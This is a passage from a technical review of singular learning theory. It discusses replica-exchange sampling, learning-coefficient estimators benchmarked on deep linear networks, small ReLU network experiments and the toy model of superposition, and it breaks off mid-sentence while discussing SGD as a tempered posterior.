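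A swap always succeeds if the colder replica, at β′, has the higher loss. The acceptance rule keeps every replica's target distribution unchanged. At β = 0 one can draw weights directly from the prior, so new starting points keep entering at the hot end and moving to colder replicas. In the cross-shaped posterior of the product network, a chain stuck on one arm can move to a hotter distribution, cross to another arm and return to the colder distribution.

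One run gives the average loss at every temperature, and integrating these averages gives the free energy. *Simultaneous Estimation of Noise Variance and Number of Peaks*, which fits spectra with a sum of peaks, combines the samples from all the replicas using the multiple histogram method.

Singular learning theory also predicts how often swaps succeed. If the excess loss has the gamma distribution described earlier, the average swap rate depends only on λ and the ratio β′/β, so one can estimate λ from the swap rate. When β′ is twice β, the rate is 78% for λ = ½, 29% for λ = 5 and 0.06% for λ = 50.

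The number of replicas needed grows roughly as √λ. For the narrow linear network with λ = 5, about 14 replicas would cover the range from β = 1/10,000 to β = 1 with a swap rate near 29%. A regular model with the same number of weights (1,010) would need about 140.

This fits the main claim of *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines* (Nagata and Watanabe, 2008) that the method helps more with singular models than with regular ones. To show that it works, they compared the free energy from their samples with the theoretical value. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) likewise recommends using the theory at general β to monitor such runs.

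The difficulty is that a sampler checked against the theory cannot then provide an independent test of the theory. If the two agree, that is evidence for both, but if they disagree, either could be wrong. Some checks don't rely on singular learning theory:

- Runs with different starting points should give the same average loss at each temperature.

- Weights should travel repeatedly between β = 0 and β = 1. If they never complete the trip, the coldest replica is still exploring wherever it began.

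- The average swap rate should equal twice the fraction of proposals in which the colder replica has the higher loss. This holds for any model when both replicas sample their correct distributions.

A run can pass the last check and still miss a region, if both replicas miss it.

In *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable*, Nagata and Mototake (2024) tested a different prediction on models with two weights. They derived how often the Metropolis algorithm accepts a large random step in one weight. In a regular model with a fixed step size, the acceptance rate falls as 1/√n, so it drops by a factor of 100 between n = 10^4 and n = 10^8. For the loss w₁²w₂², which has a cross-shaped posterior, the rate falls only as 1/log n, so it drops by a factor of 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the rate for steps in w₁ should not depend on n, while the rate for steps in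 w₂ should fall as log n/n^(1/4).

They used replica exchange to sample both posteriors and found that the acceptance rates followed the predicted curves when n and the step size were large enough. Since they shifted each theoretical curve to match the simulation at one end, the experiment tests only the shape of the curves, not their height. It shows that λ and m affect a sampler's measured acceptance rate, at least in two dimensions.

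### A network with provably fast sampling

*Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) proves that the posteriors of some nonlinear networks of any size can be sampled quickly. The network has one hidden layer of H units and N inputs, each between −1 and 1. The outgoing weights are fixed at V/H or −V/H for a constant V, so the posterior covers only the HN incoming weights. The prior is uniform over incoming weight vectors whose absolute values sum to at most one. The activation function must have bounded first and second derivatives, which allows tanh but not ReLU.

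This posterior can have many peaks, but the proof splits it into log-concave densities, whose logarithms curve downward everywhere. Such a density has no separate peaks, and known algorithms can sample it in polynomial time.

1. For each data point x_i and hidden unit k, introduce an extra variable ξ_ik, equal to w_k·x_i plus Gaussian noise.

2. Once the values of ξ are known, they add a quadratic penalty to the log posterior of the weights. If the variance of the noise is small enough, this penalty cancels all the upward curvature that the activation function causes, so the distribution of the weights given ξ is log-concave.

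3. If the network is large enough relative to the data, the distribution of ξ is log-concave too. One can then sample ξ, sample the weights given ξ, and discard ξ.

The third step needs HN ≥ C(nβ)², where C depends on V, the activation function and the range of the data. H times a logarithmic factor must also be at most nβ, which keeps the hidden layer narrow. In a favourable case, where V, the derivative bounds and the largest |y| are all 1, C is about 480. With n = 1,000 and β = 1, the network would then need about 480 million weights. At β = 1/log n, the temperature for estimating λ, it would still need 10 million weights, with at most seven hidden units and more than a million inputs.

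Repeating the inputs can always meet the size condition, because it adds weights without changing the functions the network can represent, but it also changes the prior. With a million inputs, the total input to each unit is about 0.001 in size under the prior, and tanh is almost exactly linear at that scale.

The condition also limits nβ for a fixed network, whereas the theorems of singular learning theory require nβ to go to infinity. For a network of a million weights, the guarantee stops at nβ ≈ 46. McDonald and Barron conjecture that HN ≥ Cnβ would be enough, which would extend the range considerably. They have not run the sampler, and they could not obtain both fast sampling and a guarantee of good predictions under the same conditions.

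McDonald and Barron's other paper, *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024), adds one hidden unit at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. Its proof covers Gaussian priors with a small enough variance. But each step samples from a new posterior for a single unit, so the result is not a sample from the posterior of the whole network.

The table compares these cases. "Largest size" means the largest network in the experiments or examples above, or the mathematical limit if there is one.

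| Case | What is exact | Largest size | Prediction it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | Evidence and predictions, but not the posterior over weights | Infinite width, n around 10,000 | None directly; provides a regular baseline |
| Deep linear, one output, no noise | Evidence and predictions | Any width and depth, n at most the number of inputs | Size of the constant-order term in the free energy |
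| Deep linear with noise | Evidence and predictions, after an integral over one number or a few small matrices | Any width; 101,000 weights in the example | Slope of the free energy, scaled excess loss, generalisation error |
| Discrete weights | Probability of every function | About 30 binary weights | Preference for functions with many weight settings |
| SGD compared with function probabilities | Nothing for the finite network; the reference is a Gaussian process | 1.9 million weights | Whether training favours the same functions as the posterior |
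| Parallel tempering | Nothing, but the posterior can be well sampled | Two weights in Nagata and Mototake's tests | All the main predictions, if the chains converge |
| Log-concave coupling | A guarantee of fast, accurate sampling | No upper limit, but HN ≥ C(nβ)² | Average loss at small nβ, before the singular limit applies |

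## How accurate are estimates of the learning coefficient where the true value is known?

Deep linear networks are the largest networks on which researchers can check estimates of the learning coefficient λ against the true value, because a formula gives λ for any depth and any layer widths.

### Why λ has a formula when the posterior does not

The posterior at a given sample size n depends on the particular data, the noise and the prior, whereas finding the learning coefficient λ for a linear network is a problem about polynomials.

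If a network multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, and the true function multiplies x by a matrix M, the excess loss is proportional to the average of |(BA − M)x|². As long as the inputs vary in every direction, this average lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared entries of BA − M. Constant factors don't affect the exponent in the volume law, so λ is the same for every such input distribution and every noise level.

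Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the solution, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants. The remaining step is to resolve the singularities.

Aoyagi and Watanabe did this for two-layer linear networks, and Aoyagi extended the result to any depth in 2024. Lau and colleagues restate the general formula. For two layers with H0 inputs, H1 hidden units and H2 outputs, let r be the rank of M and write p = H0 − r, q = H1 − r and s = H2 − r. If none of these three numbers exceeds the sum of the other two, the formula reduces to

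λ = ½ r(H0 + H2 − r) + ½(pq + ps + qs) − (p + q + s)²/8

plus ⅛ if p + q + s is odd. If one of the three does exceed the sum of the others, half the product of the two smaller ones replaces everything after the first term.

Two 2 × 2 matrices have eight weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 4. The formula gives 3/2 when M has rank 0, and 2 when it has rank 1 or 2. Counting constraints confirms these values. Where the solutions form a smooth surface and the loss is curved in every direction that leaves it, λ is half the number of those directions. There is one such direction for each independent constraint that defines the surface.

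- Rank 2. Both A and B must be invertible. Varying A alone can change all four entries of BA, so there are four constraints and λ = 2.

- Rank 1. The solutions form two surfaces, one on which A is singular and one on which B is singular. Each has four constraints, so its LLC is 2. The surfaces cross where both matrices are singular. There the loss behaves like u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + (det A · det B)². The three squares contribute 3/2 and the last term contributes ½ with a multiplicity of 2, just as in the product network abx. The total is again λ = 2, but with m = 2.

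- Rank 0. The solutions with A = 0 form a surface with four constraints, as do those with B = 0. On a third surface, A and B both have rank 1 and B sends A's only output direction to zero. Making A singular takes one constraint and making B cancel that direction takes two more, which gives λ = 3/2.

For a network of N layers that all have width H, Aoyagi's formula simplifies to

λ = H²/2 − ((N − 1)(H − r)² − a(N − a))/(4N)

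where a is the remainder when H − r is divided by N. Ten layers of width 1,000 have 10 million weights, so a regular model would have λ = 5 million. The linear network has λ = 275,000 at rank 0, 443,750 at rank 500 and 500,000 at full rank. However deep the network, λ never falls below H²/4 or rises above H²/2.

### The SGLD estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a solution w* in five steps.

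1. Start the chain at w* and record the loss L_n(w*).

2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a random batch of data.

3. Update the weights, with β = 1/log n:

new w = w + (ε/2)(γ(w* − w) − nβg) + √ε × Gaussian noise

4. Repeat the second and third steps T times. Discard the early part of the chain and average the batch losses over the rest.

5. Subtract L_n(w*) from the average and multiply by nβ.

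The term γ(w* − w) pulls the chain back towards the solution w*. It corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on w*, with variance 1/γ for each weight. The program already calculates the batch losses to get the gradients, so they need no extra computation.

Each setting can bias the result:

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Chain spreads too slowly; estimate too low | Numerical error; estimate too high, or the run overflows |
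| Pull γ | Chain may drift to a region with lower loss; estimate too low or even negative | Samples reflect the pull instead of the loss; estimate too low |
| Number of steps T | Chain has not settled; estimate too low | Wasted computation, and more time to drift away |
| Discarded steps | Average includes the early, low losses; estimate too low | Fewer samples, so a noisier estimate |
| Batch size | Noisier gradients, which usually spread the samples too widely | More computation |
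| Inverse temperature β | Samples reach weights where the local volume law no longer holds | Noise in the data has more influence |

The size of some of these biases is easy to calculate for a single direction in which the loss is κw²/2. This direction should add ½ to the estimate. If the gradients use the full dataset and s = nβκ + γ, its expected contribution at step T is

½ × (nβκ/s) × 1/(1 − εs/4) × (1 − (1 − εs/2)^(2T))

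The factor nβκ/s is below one because the pull keeps the samples closer to w* than the loss alone would. The next factor is the error from the finite step size, which raises the contribution by a third when εs = 1. The chain diverges once εs reaches 4. The last factor is small until T is around 1/(εs), so a shallow direction needs many more steps than a steep one.

The pull toward the starting point, set by γ, can matter even more at a singular solution. For example, with n = 1,000,000, a perfect sampler started at the crossing point of the product network, where λ = ½, would return about 0.42 with γ = 1, 0.38 with γ = 10 and 0.25 with γ = 100. Lau and colleagues recommend γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and longer runs when there are problems with the sampling chains.

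They consider the step size the most important setting. To choose it, they calculate how often a Metropolis–Hastings test would have accepted the chain's steps, without using the test to reject any, and aim for an average acceptance rate of 0.90 to 0.95. The paper's advice on reaching this range appears to be reversed, since a low acceptance rate calls for a smaller step. They also recommend running the chain until the loss is completely flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean the learning coefficient is seriously underestimated.

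### Tests on up to 100 million weights

The first version of the estimator had been checked against known values only in two-dimensional examples. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested it on deep linear networks. The later version of Lau and colleagues' paper gives the settings in detail.

Each network had a random number of layers with random widths, and its weight matrices were filled with Gaussian random numbers. Each matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random lower rank. The resulting network generated the data, so its weights were an exact solution. There were about 100 networks at each size from 1,000 to 1 million weights, 93 at 10 million and 54 at 100 million. The larger networks used a million data points and 50,000 SGLD steps, of which only the last 10% counted toward the estimate. Each run took less than 15 minutes on one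 A100 graphics processor.

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size. They were about as accurate when the chain started from weights found by gradient descent, even though this meant using the same data for both training and estimation.

These results are impressive given that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, but the conditions were favourable. The labels contained no noise, so the loss at the true solution was exactly zero, without the random fluctuation that real data would add. Some chains overflowed and produced no estimate.

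The theoretical value was also only a lower bound on the LLC that the estimator was supposed to measure. Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, which is the smallest LLC among all the solutions. The chains started at randomly generated solutions, whose LLCs can be larger. For two 2 × 2 matrices and M = 0, for example, the formula gives 3/2, but the solution with A = 0 and B invertible has an LLC of 2. Furman and Lau acknowledged the difference and expected it to be small, though they could not be certain.

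The difference between the LLC at a particular solution and the value from Aoyagi's formula is not always negligible. In the network with ten layers of width 1,000, suppose one layer has rank 500 and the other nine are invertible. Varying the rank-500 layer alone can change every entry of the product of the weight matrices, so the LLC is 500,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 443,750 for rank 500, so an estimator that matched it exactly would be 11% too low at this solution.

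### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this problem by generating solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They used Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi's result that the LLC of a solution depends only on its rank pattern, meaning the ranks of the individual weight matrices and of every product of consecutive ones. The solutions form several surfaces, as in the 2 × 2 example, and the LLC at a point is half the number of constraints on the largest surface that passes through it.

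The benchmark has two kinds of solution. In a special solution, every weight matrix and every product of consecutive matrices has the same rank r as the true function, which is the lowest rank possible. These solutions lie where many surfaces meet, and their LLC equals the global λ, so Aoyagi's formula applies. For a generic solution, Hitchcock and Hoogland choose the rank of each layer at random. To find its LLC, they list all the largest possible rank patterns compatible with it, which requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. The number of these problems grows so quickly that they could do this only for networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

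| Class | Layers | Width | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10K | 2–5 | 5–50 | Special and generic |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | Special |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Special |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | Special |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Special |

All layers in a network had the same width. Each solution started as matrices containing only zeros and ones, and the layers were then multiplied by random invertible matrices in a way that preserved the rank pattern. Each experiment used 100 learning problems, with a million data points, batches of 500, γ = 1 and one chain of 50,000 steps per problem. As in the earlier tests, only the last 10% of the steps counted.

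They compared five samplers:

- SGLD is the update described above, with the same step size for every weight.

- RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by a running average of the size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients take larger steps. It scales the added noise to match.

- AdamSGLD does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients.

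- SGHMC gives the weights momentum and applies friction to it. It is a small-batch relative of HMC without the acceptance test.

- SGNHT also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction automatically to keep the momentum at its correct average size.

### Which samplers recovered the right value

The main measure was the relative error, (λ − estimate)/λ, averaged over the networks in a class. Every sampler had some step size at which this average was close to zero, but a significant fraction of SGLD runs overflowed at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, less clear at 100,000, and narrower at 100 million.

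Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to notice, which matters for networks whose λ is unknown. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's loss spikes and its estimates become orders of magnitude larger than d/2, the maximum possible value of λ. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss.

They also measured how often each sampler ranked a pair of networks correctly, giving the larger estimate to the network with the larger true LLC. For many applications, it is enough to know whether the LLC went up or down, for instance during training. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over the widest range of step sizes, and they ranked networks correctly even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. This would be expected if a chain that has not settled underestimates every network's LLC by a similar proportion.

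But ranking these networks is fairly easy. When all layers have the same width H, λ always lies between H²/4 and H²/2, while H² varies by a factor of 16 within the 10M class. Ordering the networks by width alone would get more than 90% of pairs right. A harder and more relevant test would compare solutions with different LLCs in networks of the same shape.

The small networks come closer to such a test because they include both generic and special solutions. The ranking of the samplers changed on these networks, with SGHMC and SGNHT doing best overall. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. One possible cause is that these two samplers set their step sizes from recent gradients without correcting for this in the update, so they are not guaranteed to sample from exactly the right distribution. It is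 unknown whether the overestimate persists in large networks, where only special solutions have been tested.

SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated the LLC at special ones. This may be because the loss around a special solution is very flat in some directions. In a network with N layers, it grows in those directions only as the 2N-th power of the distance from the solution. The gradient there is almost zero near the starting point, so the chain has to spread out by random noise alone. Larger steps would speed this up but make the steep directions unstable. When tried, they did not help much and caused more runs to overflow. RMSPropSGLD can take large steps in the flat directions and small ones in the steep directions, which probably explains its advantage in large networks.

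Some underestimation at special solutions would occur even with perfect sampling. For two 2 × 2 matrices and a true rank of 1, λ is 2 everywhere, but the special solution has m = 2. With n = 1,000,000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would therefore return only about 1.92 at that solution. The estimator cannot correct for this because, as Pepin Lehalleur points out, it gives no value for m. In a wide network the same logarithmic correction is tiny compared with λ, so a large error is more likely to come from slow exploration.

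### What linear networks leave untested

The benchmark's solutions are unusual in having no small nonzero singular values. Every singular value of a layer is either exactly zero or between 0.37 and 2.7, because the random matrices that Hitchcock and Hoogland multiply by have singular values between 0.61 and 1.65. A trained network can have many small nonzero singular values, and it would then resemble the almost singular one-weight model, whose measured λ depends heavily on n.

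Linear networks also have only one family of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of constraints on some smooth surface of solutions, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in general this number is only an upper bound. Lau and colleagues give an example with one weight:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

If the true function is f₂, the only solution is w = 0. The loss grows as w¹⁶, so the true value of λ is 1/16, not the ½ that a single constraint suggests.

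A sampler that works on linear networks could fail badly on the one-weight model. The tests on linear networks with 100 million weights used a step size of 2 × 10^(−8), so the noise from 50,000 steps would move a weight by only about 0.03. With a million data points, the tempered posterior of the one-weight model is about 0.5 wide, so a chain with those settings would barely leave the minimum of the loss and would give an estimate of practically zero.

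For nonlinear networks, researchers have mostly had to rely on consistency checks. Furman and Lau used a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units to compare SGLD with MALA, a Langevin sampler that uses the full dataset and an acceptance test. The two gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. This agreement is good evidence that using small batches did little harm. It is weaker evidence that the estimates were accurate, because both samplers used the same step size and could have missed the same flat directions.

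Furman and Lau also rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which leaves the function and the true local learning coefficient unchanged. The estimate stayed the same, but only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to compensate. They do not claim that the estimator is accurate for nonlinear networks, and say that finding out would require substantial new mathematics.

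### Why does local sampling work at all?

The Gaussian pull does not confine the samples to a bounded region, so Watanabe's theorem does not cover these estimates. The theorem also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as every other solution in the region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull gives the right LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or identified the conditions.

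The region a chain samples also matters in practice. Suppose M = 0, A = 0 and B is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.05. The LLC at this solution is 2, but changing the 0.05 to zero gives a solution with an LLC of 3/2. A chain that travels much further than 0.05 will therefore sample a neighbourhood whose λ differs from the one at its starting point.

In the largest tests, the run length and step size determined which region the chains explored, and the pull toward the starting weights had almost no effect. With γ = 1, the pull would eventually hold a weight in a flat direction to within about 1 of its starting value, but this would take tens of millions of steps. The chains ran for only 50,000 steps, in which the noise moved such weights by about 0.03. This result partly answers Hitchcock and Hoogland's open question about which region a chain explores, but it does not explain why the estimates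 are accurate.

The same dependence on run length makes estimates hard to interpret when nobody knows the true value. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST and obtained LLC estimates of around 1,000 from chains of 400 steps, with ε = 10^(−5) and γ = 100. Ignoring batch noise, the formula for a single direction implies that a direction with curvature κ = 0.01 would contribute only 0.08 to the estimate instead of ½. If the network has many such directions, its true LLC could be several times the estimate.

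They also estimated the LLC of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Fixed settings make such comparisons fairer, but the estimates still depend on curvature as well as λ. With the 3,000 steps used for the learning-rate comparison, a direction needs a curvature of roughly 0.4 or more to contribute most of its ½ to the estimate. If a higher learning rate leads to solutions with less curvature, the estimate would fall even if λ stayed the same.

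## Do small nonlinear networks follow the singular predictions?

Linear networks have a known λ but only one family of degeneracy, so the theory also needs tests on networks with nonlinear units. Murfet and colleagues ran two such tests in 2020, one of the λ/n law for prediction error and one of λ itself.

### Prediction error in four small networks

Each network took three inputs and gave three outputs. It began with one or five hidden layers of five ReLU units and ended with two 3 × 3 matrices, A and then B, with either nothing or a ReLU between them. A randomly initialised copy of the network generated the data, so the network could represent the true function exactly.

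Murfet and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent, froze the early layers, and sampled only the 18 entries of A and B, or only the nine entries of B, rather than the whole posterior. They used the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses the length of each trajectory automatically. They then fitted a straight line to the average generalisation error against 1/n, and the slope of this line should be λ for a full posterior.

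| Network | A and B sampled | Only B sampled | Single trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, linear ending | 9.71 | 6.41 | 10.71 |
| Five hidden layers, linear ending | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| One hidden layer, ReLU ending | 3.12 | 3.15 | 5.34 |
| Five hidden layers, ReLU ending | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.98 |

Sampling did better than the single trained network in every case, as the theory predicts for singular models. The straight lines also fit well, with R² between 0.92 and 0.99 for the sampled networks. But regular models also follow a 1/n law, and Murfet and colleagues had no independent value of λ to compare the slopes with.

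For the networks with a linear ending, the slope would be 9/2 = 4.5 if the frozen layers were exactly right and their outputs varied in every direction. This holds whether one samples A and B or only B, because the data constrain the nine entries of the product BA. With one hidden layer, both measured slopes are higher than 4.5, presumably because the frozen layers have errors.

With five hidden layers, the slopes are much lower than 4.5. The default starting weights in PyTorch, the software that generated the true networks, cut a signal's variance by a factor of about six at each ReLU layer, so after five layers the output hardly depends on the input. If the layers have biases, there is little to learn except three constants, which gives a slope of 3/2, close to the measured 1.3.

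The Laplace approximation did far worse than sampling. Its slope was infinite for A and B together, which is unsurprising in a singular model. Singularity does not fully explain the failure, however, because the slopes were still between 1,121 and 2,155 for B alone, where the model is regular and Murfet and colleagues expected the approximation to be sound.

### A λ of 8 that measured 0.56

The second experiment did sample every weight. The network had two inputs, five ReLU hidden units and 21 weights. The true function was a sum of three, four or five ReLU units pointing in evenly spaced directions. With n = 1,000 and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 50, Murfet and colleagues ran NUTS at five temperatures around T = 9.9 and estimated λ as the slope of the average nL_n against T.

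The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for true networks with three, four and five units, compared with 10.5 for a regular model of this size. Murfet and colleagues took the increase as confirmation that λ is smaller when the true network is simpler. For five units, counting constraints gives λ = 8 rather than 0.555, so they concluded that the loss near the solutions must be much flatter than a quadratic.

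A direct calculation shows that λ is 8 in the five-unit case. Apart from the five rescalings that leave the function unchanged, the weights can move in 16 directions. Each hidden unit bends the function along a different line, so the effects of these 16 movements cannot cancel one another. The loss is therefore curved in all 16 directions, and λ = 16/2 = 8.

The sampler had probably not yet found weights that use the hidden units. At the temperatures used, nβ was only about 100. A network with all five units switched off outputs a constant and has an excess loss of about 0.066, which adds roughly 7 to the free energy. Fitting the five units adds around 45, because such a wide prior gives very little probability to the right weights. Nearly all of the tempered posterior is therefore on almost constant functions, where the data constrain only the constant and the slope is ½.

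The straight-line fit did not reveal this, since R² was above 0.97 in every case. Murfet and colleagues proposed λ estimates in small networks as a standard benchmark for any method that claims to approximate a posterior. Their example shows why the benchmark needs an algebraically derived value of λ and a check that the sampled networks have learned the function.

### The toy model of superposition

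The clearest test of jumps between regions uses a small network that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, the toy model of superposition. It compresses c features into r dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is an r × c matrix and b is a list of c biases. Chen and colleagues studied r = 2, so each feature's column of W is an arrow in the plane. Each data point has one active feature, chosen at random, with a size between 0 and 1.

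With such simple data, Chen and colleagues could integrate the squared error exactly. Suppose k of the arrows have length l and point to the corners of a regular polygon, and their biases all equal some negative number b. The average loss is a sum of three kinds of term, divided by 3c:

- Each represented feature adds (1 − l²)² − 3(1 − l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l², the error in reconstructing its size.

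- Each represented feature also adds (p + b)³/p for every other arrow whose dot product p with its own exceeds −b. This is interference, where one feature produces a false signal in another's output.

- Each missing feature adds 1.

For six features, the best pentagon has l = 1.170 and b = −0.282. Each of its five features adds 0.034 for reconstruction and 0.013 for interference, and the sixth feature, which has no arrow, adds 1, so the loss is 1.237/18 = 0.0687. In the best hexagon, every feature has an arrow, but the arrows are closer together. Each feature adds 0.145, and the loss is 0.0482.

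Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. For several of them, they also found λ, which is half the number of directions that change the loss. The network has 18 weights, and rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the arrow is short and the bias negative. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, so λ = 7.

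A variant of the pentagon gives the missing feature a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs 1/12 for it. The loss falls to 0.0618, but the three free numbers are now fixed and λ rises to 8.5. Since the hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss, this variant should never dominate the posterior.

### Which polygon should dominate

To predict which polygon dominates at a given n, Chen and colleagues approximated the free energy of each polygon by nL + λ log n plus half the squared length of its weight vector. The last term comes from the Gaussian prior and is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The formula gives these values:

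| n | Free energy, pentagon | Free energy, hexagon | Predicted share of hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64.2 | 69.3 | under 1% |
| 500 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 14% |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 50% |
| 700 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | over 99% |

The two curves cross at n = 601.

To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled the full posterior with NUTS. For each n they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points, keeping 3,000 samples per dataset. They assigned each sample to a polygon by counting the corners of the smallest convex shape containing all the arrows and the number of positive biases.

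This rule can mislabel samples that resemble no known polygon. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped the samples by similarity, ignoring rotations and reorderings, and inspected members of each group. Almost all samples were close to a known polygon above n = 400, but below that the posterior was too spread out for the labels to be reliable.

The dominant shape switched from pentagon to hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. This is good evidence that the posterior jumps between regions, and in the predicted order. The agreement between the predicted and observed sample sizes for the switch is less impressive.

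The paper's likelihood formula contains a factor of ½ that its loss formula omits. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the loss terms in the table should be half as large, which would move the predicted switch to about n = 1,300.

The constants are also uncertain, because the calculation includes the prior density at each polygon but omits the curvature of the loss around it and the volume available to the free weights. Without any constants, the predicted switch would be at about n = 445. With the factor of ½ and a difference in constants of −3 instead of +2.75, it would be at about 650. Either reading of the likelihood could therefore match the experiment.

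Finally, the prediction uses the average loss instead of the loss on each dataset. At n = 600, the free energy difference between the two polygons varies by about 4 units from one dataset to another, mostly because the missing feature takes large values more often in some datasets than in others. This shifts the switch by around 240 data points in either direction. Averaging over ten datasets leaves an error of roughly 80 data points. Chen and colleagues could have removed most of this error by using each dataset's loss at the two polygons, which is easy to compute.

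The experiment also involves only mild singularity. Each value of λ is half the number of constrained directions, and a regular model with 18 weights would have λ = 9. A Gaussian approximation that left out the flat directions would predict the same switch.

With five features, the theory predicts a switch from square to pentagon, which the samples also showed. But the loss is not analytic at the square, because its second derivatives there depend on the direction of approach, and Chen and colleagues obtained four possible values of λ, from 4 to 5.5. Depending on which value applies, their formula puts the switch between about n = 190 and n = 380.

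### When the chains get stuck or fall

NUTS worked only over a limited range of n. At n = 4,000, most chains began near the pentagon with the positive bias and rarely left it. The free energy formula gives the hexagon practically all the probability, but the hexagon's share of the samples depended mainly on how many chains happened to start there. The asymptotic formula should be most accurate at large n, but NUTS samples are least useful for testing it there.

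Chen and colleagues also used the polygons to test the SGLD estimator of λ. They started ten chains at each polygon and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The remaining chains gave estimates of 7.7 for the pentagon (true value 7), 9.0 for the hexagon (true value 8.5), and 9.9 for the pentagon with a positive bias (true value 8.5).

The discarded chains had fallen to a polygon with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this to step sizes that were too large. For the most degenerate squares, they used a step size 100 times smaller than for the pentagon. Every chain ran for 10,000 steps, so the noise could move the weights only about a tenth as far from those squares as from the pentagon.

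Smaller steps may only delay the chain's departure from the pentagon, because no loss barrier keeps it there. The pentagon's sixth bias can drift through negative values without changing the loss, and once it passes zero, the loss falls steadily until the bias reaches 1/12. A short run can still measure the pentagon's λ, even though the pentagon is not a separate minimum.

### Training follows a different path

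The same polygons appear during training. Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network with SGD on 1,000 data points, starting near a square. In some runs the loss stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly and then levelled off again. Each plateau matched a known polygon, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in 400 runs that started from posterior samples at n = 100.

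These drops differ from the posterior's jumps. A jump is a change in the posterior between different values of n, while a drop happens over training time on one fixed dataset. The posterior can concentrate in a region that is far from the current weights or behind a high barrier, but SGD has to get there step by step.

SGD's moves from the pentagon did not match the posterior. The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest jump in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD make it, even though they trained at n = 1,000, where the formula gives the hexagon over 99% of the probability. SGD did move from the pentagon to its variant with a positive bias, which has lower loss, even though the formula makes the original pentagon about 30 times as probable at n = 1,000. The variant becomes more probable only at about n = 1,600.

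Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a limited connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior also switches between the same two regions at some sample size n. Free energy curves supported this for all but two of the transitions they had seen, and were inconclusive for those two. Since SGD lowers the loss, such a switch will usually exist as long as λ rises. The hypothesis thus mostly amounts to a claim that training moves to regions with a larger λ. Many of the λ values for the squares were rough estimates, such as 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

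### Does late SGD sample a tempered posterior?

SGD would be closer to Bayesian inference if the distribution of its weights converged to a tempered posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard argument for when this happens. SGD estimates the gradient from a random batch, so each step is a gradient step plus noise, like a Langevin step. If the steps are small and the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights, their long-run distribution is a tempered posterior.

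Matching an SGD step to a Langevin step gives SGD's effective temperature. The corresponding value of nβ is 2B/(ησ²), where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and σ² is the single-example gradient variance. This value doesn't depend on the number of data points n, so SGD with fixed settings doesn't become more concentrated as n grows, as a posterior would.

Gradient noise in real networks is very uneven, and earlier proofs also assumed that the loss is quadratic around each minimum. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to drop the second assumption. They start from how far the weights travel. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows as √t. In small networks trained on a synthetic dataset, they found that the weights moved faster than this at first and more slowly later. They model the slow phase as diffusion through a porous material:

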